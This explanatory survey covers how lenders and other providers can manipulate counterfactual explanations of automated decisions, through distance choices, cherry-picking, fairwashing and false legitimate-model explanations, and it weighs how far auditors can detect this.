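# Manipulating Counterfactual Explanations to Give Irrelevant or Discriminatory Recourse

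## Counterfactual explanations and the points where they can be tampered with

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an automated decision about a person to go the other way. Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to sort applicants, and a rejected applicant usually wants to know what to do next. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation and illustrated it with a lender that refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation even if they do not understand the model and the lender does not disclose how it works.

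The idea has since reached the courts. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Her dispute with the agency over what it had to tell her led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court said it could be appropriate to give her what is effectively a counterfactual explanation, by telling her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result.

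Recourse is the set of changes that a decision-maker tells a rejected person to make to obtain the favourable decision. It should involve only actionable features, which the person can change, such as debt, and not age or place of birth. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, also distinguish features that can change in only one direction (a person can gain a doctorate but not lose it) and features that can change but that a lender should not ask anyone to change, such as being married. A model that relies on fixed features may leave some people with no recourse, or with only nominal recourse, such as raising an income from 50,000 dollars to a million.

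A counterfactual is valid if the model classifies the changed input favourably. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment.

### How the search finds an answer

Producing a counterfactual is a search problem. The trained model stays fixed, and an algorithm looks for an altered version of the applicant's record that the model approves and that lies as close as possible to the real one. Wachter and colleagues write the task as

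$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ the altered record, $f$ the model's score and $y'$ the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises an altered record whose score misses the target. The second penalises distance from the real record. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the first counts against the second, and the search raises it step by step until the score comes close enough to the target.

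The distance $d$ has to compare unlike things, since a euro of debt and a month of employment have no common unit. As a first choice Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\operatorname{median}_{j}\,\bigl|x_{j,k}-\operatorname{median}_{l}\,x_{l,k}\bigr|$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of debt is the median of the gaps between each person's debt and the median debt in the data. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less where people differ widely and more where they hardly differ. Adding up absolute differences, without squaring them, also favours answers that alter only a few features, and these are easier to put in a letter.

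This distance also serves as the cost of recourse, a rough proxy for the effort the changes take. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) call their own distance function in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* ad hoc, and say that using ad hoc functions is general practice because real-world effort is hard to compute. The MAD measures how spread out a population is, so it can't show whether a particular person can find 3,000 euros.

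In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a linear score, and an applicant is 1.0 point short of approval. Three features could close the gap.

| Feature | Effect on the score | MAD | Change needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | +0.2 per 1,000 euros | 2 (thousand euros) | 5,000 euros more | 2.5 |
| Debt | −0.3 per 1,000 euros | 1.5 (thousand euros) | about 3,333 euros less | 2.22 |
| Time with the same phone company | +0.05 per month | 6 (months) | 20 months more | 3.33 |

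The search recommends cutting debt by about 3,333 euros. Because the score is linear, the feature that needs the smallest change relative to its MAD is the one with the largest product of weight and MAD. This product is 0.45 for debt, 0.40 for savings and 0.30 for phone months.

Even this unmanipulated answer applies only if every other variable stays constant, as Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual requires. An applicant who repays the 3,333 euros out of savings gains 1.0 point on debt but loses 0.67 on savings, and is still rejected. To be approved, the applicant would have to repay 10,000 euros from savings.

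All three answers in the table are valid, as are countless mixtures, such as saving 2,500 euros more while owing 1,667 euros less, at a distance of 2.36. The distance function, not the model, singles out the debt answer. If the lender counts plain euros and months and leaves out the MAD, the smallest distance is 20, and the same search on the same model returns the advice to stay with the phone company. That change would be irrelevant because it flips the decision without altering the applicant's ability to repay, which the model is meant to predict.

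Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 needed one of 8.4, far above the top of the scale. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

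The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares the explanations that several counterfactual algorithms gave for one refused applicant in an Australian credit data set. One algorithm changed only the bank account entry, another changed only the figure for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex and age.

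Having several possible answers can help applicants, who can then choose among them. Ustun and colleagues want lenders to send a whole list, which they call a flipset. Their hypothetical applicant could reduce five credit cards to three or cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. An applicant who receives only one option depends on whoever chose it, and a lender facing a possible discrimination complaint does not choose with the applicant's interests in mind. An adversary can exploit this control over which option the applicant sees.

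### Comparing groups

The cost of recourse also gives a way to compare groups. Slack and colleagues take the average cost among rejected members of a protected group, subtract the average among rejected people outside it, and ignore the sign:

$$\text{recourse gap}=\Bigl|\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^{-}_{\mathrm{pr}}}\bigl[d(x,A(x))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^{-}_{\mathrm{np}}}\bigl[d(x,A(x))\bigr]\;\Bigr|$$

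$D^{-}_{\mathrm{pr}}$ and $D^{-}_{\mathrm{np}}$ are the rejected people inside and outside the protected group, and $A(x)$ is the counterfactual that algorithm $A$ returns for person $x$. Under this definition, a model is recourse fair if the gap stays below a chosen threshold. The gap is one of several measures of fair recourse, and it depends on $A$ and $d$ as well as on the model, so two auditors with different software can reach different conclusions about the same lender.

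*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) suggests how much the choice of $A$ matters. Cavus and Yardimci computed 3,357 counterfactuals across five credit and income data sets, three types of model and three search methods, with groups defined by sex, age or length of credit history. They measured the gap between groups in one direction only, counting it as zero whenever the disadvantaged group had the easier path. The gap in distance differed significantly between search methods (p = 0.014) but not between model types (p = 0.058). A method that points each applicant to the nearest approved person in the data put a heavier burden on disadvantaged groups. An evolutionary search, which can construct new records and does not depend on how many similar people the data contain, brought the gap close to zero.

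With only five data sets, a p-value of 0.058 is weak grounds for concluding that the type of model makes no difference. The effect of the search method is better supported. In this experiment, an ordinary technical choice shifted the burden between groups without anyone intending it, so a lender that made the same choice on purpose would look the same as one that made it by accident.

### Six steps and who controls them

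An explanation can be tampered with at six points before it reaches the applicant: the training data, the model trained on them, the applicant's record that the model scores, the search for counterfactuals, the selection of one (by a person or by a rule someone sets), and the message that presents it. The table gives one example of tampering at each point, using the constructed loan. The first two rows assume that the applicant's shortfall stays at 1.0.

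| Step | Who can act | Tampering in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A data contributor, meaning anyone whose records enter the training set | False records shrink the learned weight on debt from 0.3 to 0.2. Cutting debt now costs 3.33, and the search recommends saving 5,000 euros instead. |
| Model | The model owner | The owner trains a model that gives 0.1 points per month with the phone company. Ten more months close the gap at a cost of 1.67, the cheapest answer. |
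| Input | Someone who alters a record, such as a clerk or a data supplier | An extra 1,000 euros of debt on file widens the shortfall to 1.3, and the advice rises to 4,333 euros. |
| Search | The explanation provider | The provider measures distance in plain euros and months, and the search returns the phone company answer. |
| Selection | The explanation provider | The search returns all three answers, and the provider sends the one about the phone company. |
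| Message | The explanation provider | The provider writes that the applicant must repay 6,000 euros, when 3,333 would do. |

The explanation provider generates, selects and sends the explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that the provider need not own the model, so they concentrate on the explanation stage, where a provider needs no authority over the data or the training. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) divide the procedure into the models considered, the methods that generate counterfactuals, and the criterion that ranks the results. Someone who controls only the methods and the criterion can still steer the advice substantially without writing anything false. A manipulated search or selection step can still yield a valid counterfactual, meaning that an applicant who follows it will be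 approved if the model and the rest of the applicant's record stay the same.

The message is the only place where a provider can simply lie. The Austrian case shows why a recipient might suspect a lie. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information, including her score, that showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court that referred the case to Luxembourg saw clear indications that the information was contrary to the facts. It did not say that anyone had falsified the information on purpose, and an outsider could not distinguish deliberate falsification from a mix-up inside the company.

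When the tampering happens earlier in the process, the provider can be entirely honest. In the table's second row, the search works correctly and the provider accurately reports the best answer. The advice is still worthless because the model favors people who stay with the same phone company, and rerunning the search would produce the same advice.

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker changes: the data, the model, or both. Several of these attacks change the explanation while leaving the model's predictions roughly as they were, so an owner who checks only accuracy would not notice them. Much of the work they survey targets other kinds of explanation, often on images, and especially feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. That work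 does not prove that a loan applicant's counterfactual is equally easy to manipulate. A credit record has a few dozen fields at most, and Goethals and colleagues concede that altered entries may be more noticeable in such a table than altered pixels in a photograph.

One party may hold several of these powers. A bank that trains its own model, keeps its own records and writes its own letters controls nearly every row of the table. Slack and colleagues study such an adversary, a model owner who trains the model and also plans small changes to the records of a favoured group. At the other extreme, a data contributor may control only a few training records and never learn which applicants their tampering harmed.

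### What an adversary might want

One aim of manipulation is to recommend irrelevant changes, usually for money. Goethals and colleagues imagine a rejected job applicant who reads that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, and sees an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. A lender with a stake in the phone company from the constructed example would have the same incentive to prefer the 20-month answer. Such advice can still be accurate about the model because, as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, which may not match reality. These are scenarios, and Goethals and colleagues do not present them as documented cases.

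Another is to make recourse harder for a particular group. The model can treat everyone alike while the discrimination occurs in the letters. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider who gives favoured applicants small, practical suggestions and tells the others to raise their income enormously or change their age. The group need not be one that the law protects; an employer might do this to applicants with certain health conditions. Suppose the lender in the constructed example sends the debt answer to men and the phone company answer to women, and every applicant is 1.0 point short. Men then face a cost of 2.22 and women 3.33, a gap of 1.11. Approval rates on the day of the decision do not show this gap, because the lender has not changed any decisions. An auditor who generates fresh counterfactuals from the model will not find it either, and would have to collect the letters.

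With the third aim, hiding discrimination, the model discriminates but the letters look fair. Researchers call this use of explanations fairwashing. Hinns and colleagues give a fictional case in which Bob's loan model uses income, gender and years worked, and rejects Alice. Two counterfactuals are valid. Alice would have been accepted with 10,000 more in income and two more years of work, or if she had identified as male. Bob has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, which favors the second, but he sends her the first. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted, without learning that her gender had counted against her.

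Alice could not have worked this out from the letter. As Wachter and colleagues explained in 2017, a counterfactual includes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on race. In their law school example, a single network, biased against Black students, scored all the students. The MAD-weighted counterfactuals for Black students included becoming white, while those for white students never involved race.

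Good practice in recourse also helps fairwashers. It forbids the search to alter protected attributes, because a woman cannot act on being told that she would have succeeded as a man. Cavus and Yardimci impose this rule in their experiments. DiCE, a widely used counterfactual algorithm, takes a list of the features it may change, and Goethals and colleagues observe that a provider who leaves sensitive features off the list will never produce an explanation that flags discrimination. A provider following good practice and one hiding bias therefore run the same software with the same settings. The resulting explanations may be good advice, but they are close to useless as evidence about bias, so a person who wants both needs two different searches.

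Tampering with counterfactual explanations is different from two other problems. In the first, applicants game a model by changing their own inputs to win approval they do not merit. Ustun and colleagues assign this problem to a separate field called strategic classification. In the second, outsiders use a model's answers to copy the model or to work out whose records trained it. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) call these attacks model extraction and membership inference in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy.

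## Choosing a misleading explanation from many valid ones

Most decisions have many valid counterfactuals, so an explanation provider can mislead a rejected applicant by giving them the one that serves its own interests. This freedom comes from what researchers call the disagreement problem, in which different explanation methods, and even repeated runs of one method, explain the same decision differently. Goethals and colleagues point out that a complex model's decision generally has no "true internal reason", so nobody can settle the disagreement by checking which explanation is correct.

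They describe several ways to exploit this. The most obvious is to switch between counterfactual algorithms, which disagreed widely about the refused Australian applicant. Switching to a different type of explanation, such as a ranking of features by importance, is riskier because applicants who compare letters would notice the change of format.

A provider can also keep one method and rerun it, since many searches start from a random point and end at different answers. Wachter and colleagues run their search several times from random starting values, to avoid getting stuck on a poor answer, and keep the best result. A dishonest provider would instead keep the result most convenient for it. If a convenient answer comes up in one run out of ten, 30 independent runs have a 96% chance of producing it at least once, and each run takes little computing time.

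A lender can get a misleading explanation faster by restricting the search. In the constructed loan example, a lender that tells the software not to alter debt or savings gets the explanation about the phone company on the first run. The same setting keeps sex or race out of DiCE's explanations.

Changing a parameter is harder to spot, because the provider can name a respectable method and still get the answer it wants. In the loan example, the search divides each change by the feature's MAD, which was 6 months for time with the same phone company. The provider could double that MAD to 12 months.

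| Feature | Change needed | Cost with a phone MAD of 6 | Cost with a phone MAD of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5,000 euros more | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Debt | about 3,333 euros less | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Time with the same phone company | 20 months more | 3.33 | 1.67 |

The search now recommends 20 more months with the phone company, although the model has not changed and would still approve the applicant after any of the three changes. The provider doesn't need to double the phone MAD, because any value above 9 months changes the recommendation. At 9 months, the scaled distance for the phone change is 20 / 9 = 2.22, the same as for repaying the debt.

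The provider can also get the new figure from real data, because a MAD depends on whose records go into it. For five people who have been with their phone company for 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, the MAD is 6 months. For five others with 6, 18, 30, 42 and 54 months, it is 12. A lender could use its recent applicants or its existing customers and defend either choice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the spread of the data cannot by itself put different features on a common scale, so someone has to decide subjectively how a month compares with a euro.

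The altered scale also makes the lender look better by reducing the lowest cost of recourse from 2.22 to 1.67. But on the original scale, the applicant now faces a cost of 3.33, 50% more than the cost of repaying the debt.

### How much choice a provider has

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how often a provider could keep a feature out of an explanation or bring one in. They trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network on each of 40 tabular data sets, then explained 200 decisions by each model with twelve methods, which gave 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals. The other two are SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, and Anchors, which gives an if-then rule that is enough to determine the decision.

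For each decision, they measured the share of features that at least one explanation left unchanged and the share that at least one changed. By choosing among the methods, a provider could leave out any feature in the first group or include any in the second. The averages for the counterfactual algorithms were as follows.

| Algorithms available | Can leave out (random forest / neural network) | Can bring in (random forest / neural network) |
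|---|---|---|
| Four that look only for small changes | 97.0% / 97.8% | 37.4% / 35.6% |
| Six that also look for realistic records | 98.6% / 98.4% | 57.5% / 59.2% |
| All ten | 99.6% / 99.6% | 62.1% / 63.3% |

The kind of model made almost no difference, but the data set mattered a great deal for bringing features in. With all ten algorithms, the share ranged from about 20% to 100% depending on the data set.

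One example comes from the Adult data set, which records people's jobs, families and incomes. Researchers use it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted that a 26-year-old Native American or Alaskan woman did not. Nine of the ten algorithms found a counterfactual for her, and six of those nine changed her sex or her race. Of the other three, two raised only her capital gains, and DiCE raised her capital gains and her age. If a bank used such a model to decide on loans, it could choose one of these three to show her, and she would have no hint that her sex or race might have mattered.

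The 99.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. A counterfactual usually changes only a few features, so it leaves out most of them anyway. In the random forest tests, the algorithm with the shortest explanations changed about 16% of the features, so a provider using it alone, with no intent to hide anything, would leave out about 84%. The averages also count every feature equally, including those the model barely uses. A provider with something to hide would want to avoid a feature the model relies on, which is likely to be harder. Finally, the measure covers only one feature at a time, but a provider that wants to conceal a bias against women may need a single explanation that avoids sex, marital status and family relationship together. The study did not count how often such an explanation exists.

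The study ran each algorithm with only one group of settings, so a provider that also varied the settings or reran the random searches would have more explanations to choose from than the study counted.

The figures for including a feature matter more for a provider with something to sell. On average, such a provider could include about three in five features in an explanation, even though the method does not push the search to include them.

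### What the provider gains

Even a well-meaning provider has to decide what is good for someone else. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying six more months in the same job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is better. If the applicant needs the money now and has a better-paid job on offer, it is more useful to mention income, as long as the shorter time in the new job does not count too heavily against them. The lender can find out which applies only by prying into the applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues argue that the power to choose what to disclose leads to paternalism at best and "self-dealing" at worst.

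Whether having several explanations helps therefore depends largely on whether the provider and the recipient want the same thing. A hospital and its patient usually do, so both can benefit, but a bank and a customer who suspects discrimination do not. Goethals and colleagues list what a provider in the bank's position might want, beginning with hiding bias, as Bob did with Alice. A company can avoid blame in a similar way. For example, the maker of a self-driving car could explain a crash by pointing to something the driver did, even though a design change would also have prevented it.

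A provider may also want to act on a preference that is not built into the model, for example by sending unwanted applicants advice they cannot use. Others may want to sway the public. For example, someone with a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate could publish only the explanations about language and employment, omit those about government support, and use this selection to argue for stricter entry rules.

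The remaining motive for choosing a misleading explanation is profit. Lenders often set an interest rate as well as decide whether to lend. Goethals and colleagues note that a lender could explain how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most. An applicant might learn what change would secure a loan at 12%, but not that a slightly larger change would secure one at 8%.

*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene et al., 2023) describes how a company could sell advertising space beside an explanation. On its proposed "explanation platform", advertisers would bid in a fraction of a second to appear next to a particular piece of advice. In the paper's fictional example, a job applicant named Sally could get an interview by learning Python or by taking an MBA at a top business school. Learning Python would take far less time and money. But if business schools pay more per click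 than Python course providers do, the employer has a reason to recommend the MBA.

They estimated the effect with a simulation. They trained a random forest on German credit records, used DiCE to explain its decisions on 330 applicants, and scaled the advertising income up to their estimate of 75.5 million credit card applications by Americans a year. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times the usual price for a click beside the property, housing, telephone or employment feature.

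| What the lender does | Projected yearly income | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Uses DiCE's standard settings | $4.5 million | |
| Searches the four valuable features first | $9.4 million | 110% |
| Adds the telephone feature to every explanation without it | $11.2 million | 151% |
| Rejects more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% |
| Rejects more applicants and adds the telephone feature | $45.1 million | 907% |

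Greene and colleagues call an explanation with needless additions a spam explanation. In the loan example, a lender could write that the applicant would have got the loan with 3,333 euros less debt and three more months at the phone company. This is true, but the reduction in debt alone would have been enough, and the applicant cannot tell which of the two changes was unnecessary.

To reject more applicants, the lender must control the decision threshold, not just which explanations to give. This is also the most harmful of the strategies. Judging from the published prices and totals, the stricter threshold raised rejections from 41 of the 330 applicants to 218. The projected income leaves out what the lender would lose by turning away so many customers.

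These percentages depend heavily on the assumed tenfold price, and the platform is hypothetical. Averaged over 75.5 million applications, earnings are about 6 cents per application with the standard settings and about 13 cents when the search starts with valuable features. A bank is unlikely to risk its reputation for an extra 7 cents per application. A provider that steers people towards its own expensive product could earn much more, but the simulation does not cover that case.

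Providers may also search selectively without any plan to deceive. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which scientists switch the variables they compare until a result looks statistically significant, or stop collecting data once one does. Someone who generates thousands of counterfactuals and filters them by what each audience wants to hear will find one to suit each audience. A company could give its regulator and its customer incompatible explanations.

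In an example from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have received the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Nobody can become younger, so a provider that follows the usual advice on recourse sends the explanation about debt and income. The applicant then has a plan but does not know that age was the main reason for the refusal, and so has no reason to challenge it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should first help people understand the main reasons for a decision, even when they cannot act on those reasons.

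Choosing a misleading explanation is only partly like p-hacking. A p-hacked finding is often false, but this applicant would get the loan after paying off the debt and earning more, if the model stayed the same. The explanation misleads because the applicant will take it as the main reason for the rejection. In this case, the bank could solve the problem by sending both explanations.

### When choosing becomes cherry-picking

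Every provider has to choose somehow, so an accusation of manipulation needs a standard. Hinns and colleagues offer a formal one. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models the provider considers and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of explanation methods. For an applicant $x$, the available explanations are

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{A}}(x)=\{A_f(x)\;:\;f\in\mathcal{F},\;A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $A$ gives for model $f$. If a method makes random choices, each random seed (the number that fixes those choices) counts as a separate method, so $A_f(x)$ is always a single explanation. A utility function $u(x,e)$ gives each explanation $e$ a score, for instance a higher score for changing fewer features. Sorting the explanations by score, with a fixed rule for ties, gives each one a position, $\mathrm{rank}_x(e)$. A provider cherry-picks when it reports an explanation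 with

$$\mathrm{rank}_x(e)>1$$

The definition assumes that the provider chose a sensible ranking before seeing the results, but it doesn't address whether the ranking is fair. Under this definition, a lender that adopts a phone MAD of 12 in advance and always sends the explanation that ranks first is not cherry-picking, even if its advice is useless.

An example shows how much the ranking matters. A loan model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros in a temporary job. The provider has five valid counterfactuals. The distance column gives each change in income or age as a fraction of that feature's range across the applicant and the five counterfactuals, and counts a change of gender or contract type as 1.

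| Explanation | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | 30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | 26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | 35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | 30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the provider ranks explanations by how few features they change (their sparsity), e1 comes first, and it tells the applicant that being a man would have helped. If the provider ranks them by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, e3 comes first, and it does not mention gender. Incomes in the table span 10,000 euros and ages span 5 years, so the two distances are

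$$d(e_1)=\sqrt{0.3^2+1^2}\approx1.044,\qquad d(e_3)=\sqrt{0.1^2+1^2+0.2^2}\approx1.025$$

A provider that promised to send the candidate with the fewest changes, but sent e3, would be cherry-picking. But it can instead look at the five candidates first, see that e3 ranks first by distance, and then announce that it ranks by distance. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider leaves out the ranking it actually used. Both rankings are standard, so the announcement doesn't arouse suspicion.

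Small changes to the distance formula can also change the ranking. If the provider scaled income over a range of 15,000 euros instead of 10,000, e1 would be nearer than e3, at 1.020 against 1.022. If it instead added up the scaled changes without squaring them, e1 and e3 would tie at 1.3. A provider that wants to avoid mentioning gender only needs to find one defensible formula that puts e3 first.

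### What an auditor can find out

Detection depends on the auditor's access, which Hinns and colleagues divide into three levels. At the highest level, the auditor has the code, models, methods, random seeds and stated ranking, and can rerun the whole procedure. Their test uses the Adult data, a random forest and the random version of DiCE. A fictional provider, Bob, runs DiCE with ten seeds, which gives him ten explanations to choose from for each person. He secretly avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status.

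If Bob says that he always sends the explanation at the shortest distance, his auditor, Alice, catches him by rerunning the searches and finding that he sometimes passed over a nearer one. If he instead says that he sends the explanation with the fewest changes, she finds no discrepancy among the first 10 people. Among the first 100, she finds 8 for whom an explanation with fewer changes existed. Many explanations tie on the number of changed features, so Bob can choose the one he prefers among them without contradicting his claim.

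This result is more encouraging for auditors than the paper's conclusion that detection is "extremely limited in practice". If 8% is the typical rate, an auditor who checked a random sample of 10 people would miss Bob's manipulation about 43% of the time, but one who checked 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time. A larger audit therefore works when Bob has named a ranking that differs from the one he used. It does not help if he examined all the results first and named a ranking that fits them. Rerunning his declared procedure also cannot reveal other methods or seeds that he tried and never mentioned.

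At the middle level, the auditor cannot reproduce the explanations exactly, perhaps because the company keeps its model private or did not record its seeds. The auditor might instead look for signs of poor quality, on the theory that a provider who avoids the best explanations will send worse ones. Hinns and colleagues tested that theory with 200 runs on the same 500 people. They varied the model's seed 50 times and the search's seed 50 times, and ran each version once with every feature open to change and once with the sensitive features locked.

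In 25 of the 100 pairs, the run with locked features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted run. The random version of DiCE replaces one of the applicant's values with a value from someone else's record, then tries two at a time, then three, and stops at the first success. Locking some features can prevent it from making pointless replacements. Distance and realism also varied so much with the seed that the restricted explanations did not stand out.

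An auditor who could run all 100 pairs might still detect an average difference, since the locked runs used fewer changes in only a quarter of them. But a real auditor usually has one set of explanations from one provider and no unmanipulated set to compare it with. The experiment also covers a single data set and mainly one random search method. A method that always returned the same answer would leave less random variation to conceal manipulation, although the provider could still switch between methods.

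At the lowest level of access, the auditor has only the explanations, such as letters pooled by rejected applicants or journalists. Finding one better explanation that the provider could have sent would prove cherry-picking, but proving that the provider did not cherry-pick would require ruling out every alternative. If the auditor knows nothing about the models and methods, any explanation might have been available, and Hinns and colleagues show that the letters alone cannot establish whether the provider cherry-picked.

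Knowing what kind of model the lender uses helps a little in detecting misleading explanations. Suppose the lender's letters tell applicants of one gender to raise their income above 50,000 and applicants of the other to bring it below 50,000. No linear model could have produced both letters, because a linear score moves everyone in the same direction when income rises. A lender that claims to use one has therefore misdescribed its procedure. The general version of this argument relies on the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. But the argument can't be used to catch a provider that chooses among valid explanations. In the loan example, the advice about debt, savings and the phone company all fits the same linear score.

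Because checks after the fact work poorly, Hinns and colleagues want to limit the provider's choices. They ask regulators to agree on a procedure for each field in advance, and software developers to let users fix every random seed. They also say that providers should disclose all their settings, including the length of the search in steps, since running time depends on the computer, and that auditors should rerun the declared procedure with other seeds to see how easily the explanations change.

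### Sending several explanations

Giving an applicant several explanations can also help them. Ustun and colleagues want lenders to send a flipset, which contains several options. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several diverse counterfactuals, because a single one may point to something the person cannot change even though another change would work. With a list, the lender doesn't have to guess at the applicant's circumstances.

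How well a list of explanations exposes hidden bias depends on who chooses it. If the woman in the Adult data received all nine explanations, she would see that six reach the better outcome partly by changing her sex or race. If the provider chose three of the nine, it could send only the three that change neither. She could then get better advice than from a single explanation but learn no more about discrimination.

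Brughmans and colleagues warn that sending every counterfactual may overwhelm the recipient, which defeats the purpose of explaining. They also consider merging many counterfactuals into a summary, but the provider would then choose the merging method, and different methods might again give conflicting results.

Barocas and colleagues raise the commercial objection that enough explanations will eventually reveal the model. With a simple model this happens quickly. In the loan example, a single letter with three options reveals the relative weights of all three features. It shows that 5,000 euros of savings, 3,333 euros of debt and 20 months with the phone company are worth the same number of points, so 1,000 euros of debt counts as much as six months with the phone company, and 1,000 euros of savings as much as four. A complicated model would take many more letters to reconstruct, but Barocas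 and colleagues expect firms to resist any form of explanation that fails to protect their intellectual property.

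## Giving a false reason that the recipient cannot check

A provider that picks the most convenient of several valid counterfactuals still describes the model it uses. A provider can also explain a different model from the one that made the decision. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. Because that is illegal, the bouncer gives a reason the person is likely to accept, such as white shoes. The person can see that their shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people with white shoes.

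Customers of an online service are in the same position. The model runs on the company's server, so they send in their data and get back a decision and an explanation without seeing the model or its training data.

### Why one explanation cannot expose the lie

Le Merrer and Trédan split a person's record $x$ into legitimate features $x_l$ and discriminatory features $x_d$. They count as discriminatory any feature the provider does not want to mention. The law may forbid its use, but the provider may also want to protect a trade secret, stop customers from gaming the model or avoid bad press. A model $C$ is legitimate if changing the discriminatory features never changes its decision:

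$$C(x_l,x_d)=C(x_l,x_d')\quad\text{for all }x_l,\;x_d,\;x_d'$$

A dishonest provider runs its real, discriminatory model on a person and gets a decision $y$. It then builds a legitimate model $C'$ that gives the same decision for this one person, so that $C'(x_l)=y$. It sends the person the real decision with an explanation of $C'$. Le Merrer and Trédan call this a public relations attack.

A suitable $C'$ always exists. To justify a refusal, the provider could use a model that refuses only people whose legitimate features exactly match the applicant's. That explanation would amount to "because it is specifically you" and convince nobody. But the provider has many alternatives. Every legitimate model that approves the applicant has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, so exactly half of all possible legitimate models give the decision the provider needs. Some of these models are absurd,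 though, and the count doesn't show how many would yield a believable explanation.

The impossibility proof follows directly, because whatever the applicant receives, an honest provider whose real model was $C'$ would have sent exactly the same thing. The applicant can check that the explanation fits their record and agrees with the decision, and it does both.

The proof assumes that the applicant gets a single response and knows nothing about the model or about other people's results. It also assumes that the provider is not committed to one model in advance, so it can invent a new $C'$ for each person. Finally, it assumes that the applicant considers every legitimate model possible. Someone who is told that they were refused a mortgage because of a 50-euro debt has good reason to be suspicious but cannot prove that the explanation is false.

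Le Merrer and Trédan show how to carry out the attack on a decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. In their example, a club admits people in disguise if they are under 60 and refuses them otherwise. The algorithm copies the tree and follows the applicant's path through it. It deletes each question about age, keeping only the branch the applicant took. It keeps each legitimate question but replaces the other branch with the opposite decision. The club can then tell a disguised 62-year-old that it refuses people in disguise, and a disguised 49-year-old that it admits them. Because the method only prunes an existing tree, a provider can repeat it for every applicant with little computation.

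### How two answers can expose it

Suppose a lender approves everyone who owes up to 6,000 euros. It approves people who owe more only if they are under 60. Ana and Bea apply with identical finances, and the lender removes age from both explanations.

| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 62 |
| Savings | 4,000 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Debt | 9,000 euros | 9,000 euros |
| Decision | Approved | Refused |
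| Explanation | Debts above 6,000 euros are acceptable | Debts above 6,000 euros are too high |

Bea's explanation is believable on its own. Ana's is a little odd, but she got the loan and has no reason to question it. If they compare letters, they will see that no single model could have produced both.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two such records an incoherent pair. They match on every legitimate feature, but the model decides them differently:

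$$x_l^1=x_l^2\quad\text{and}\quad C(x^1)\neq C(x^2)$$

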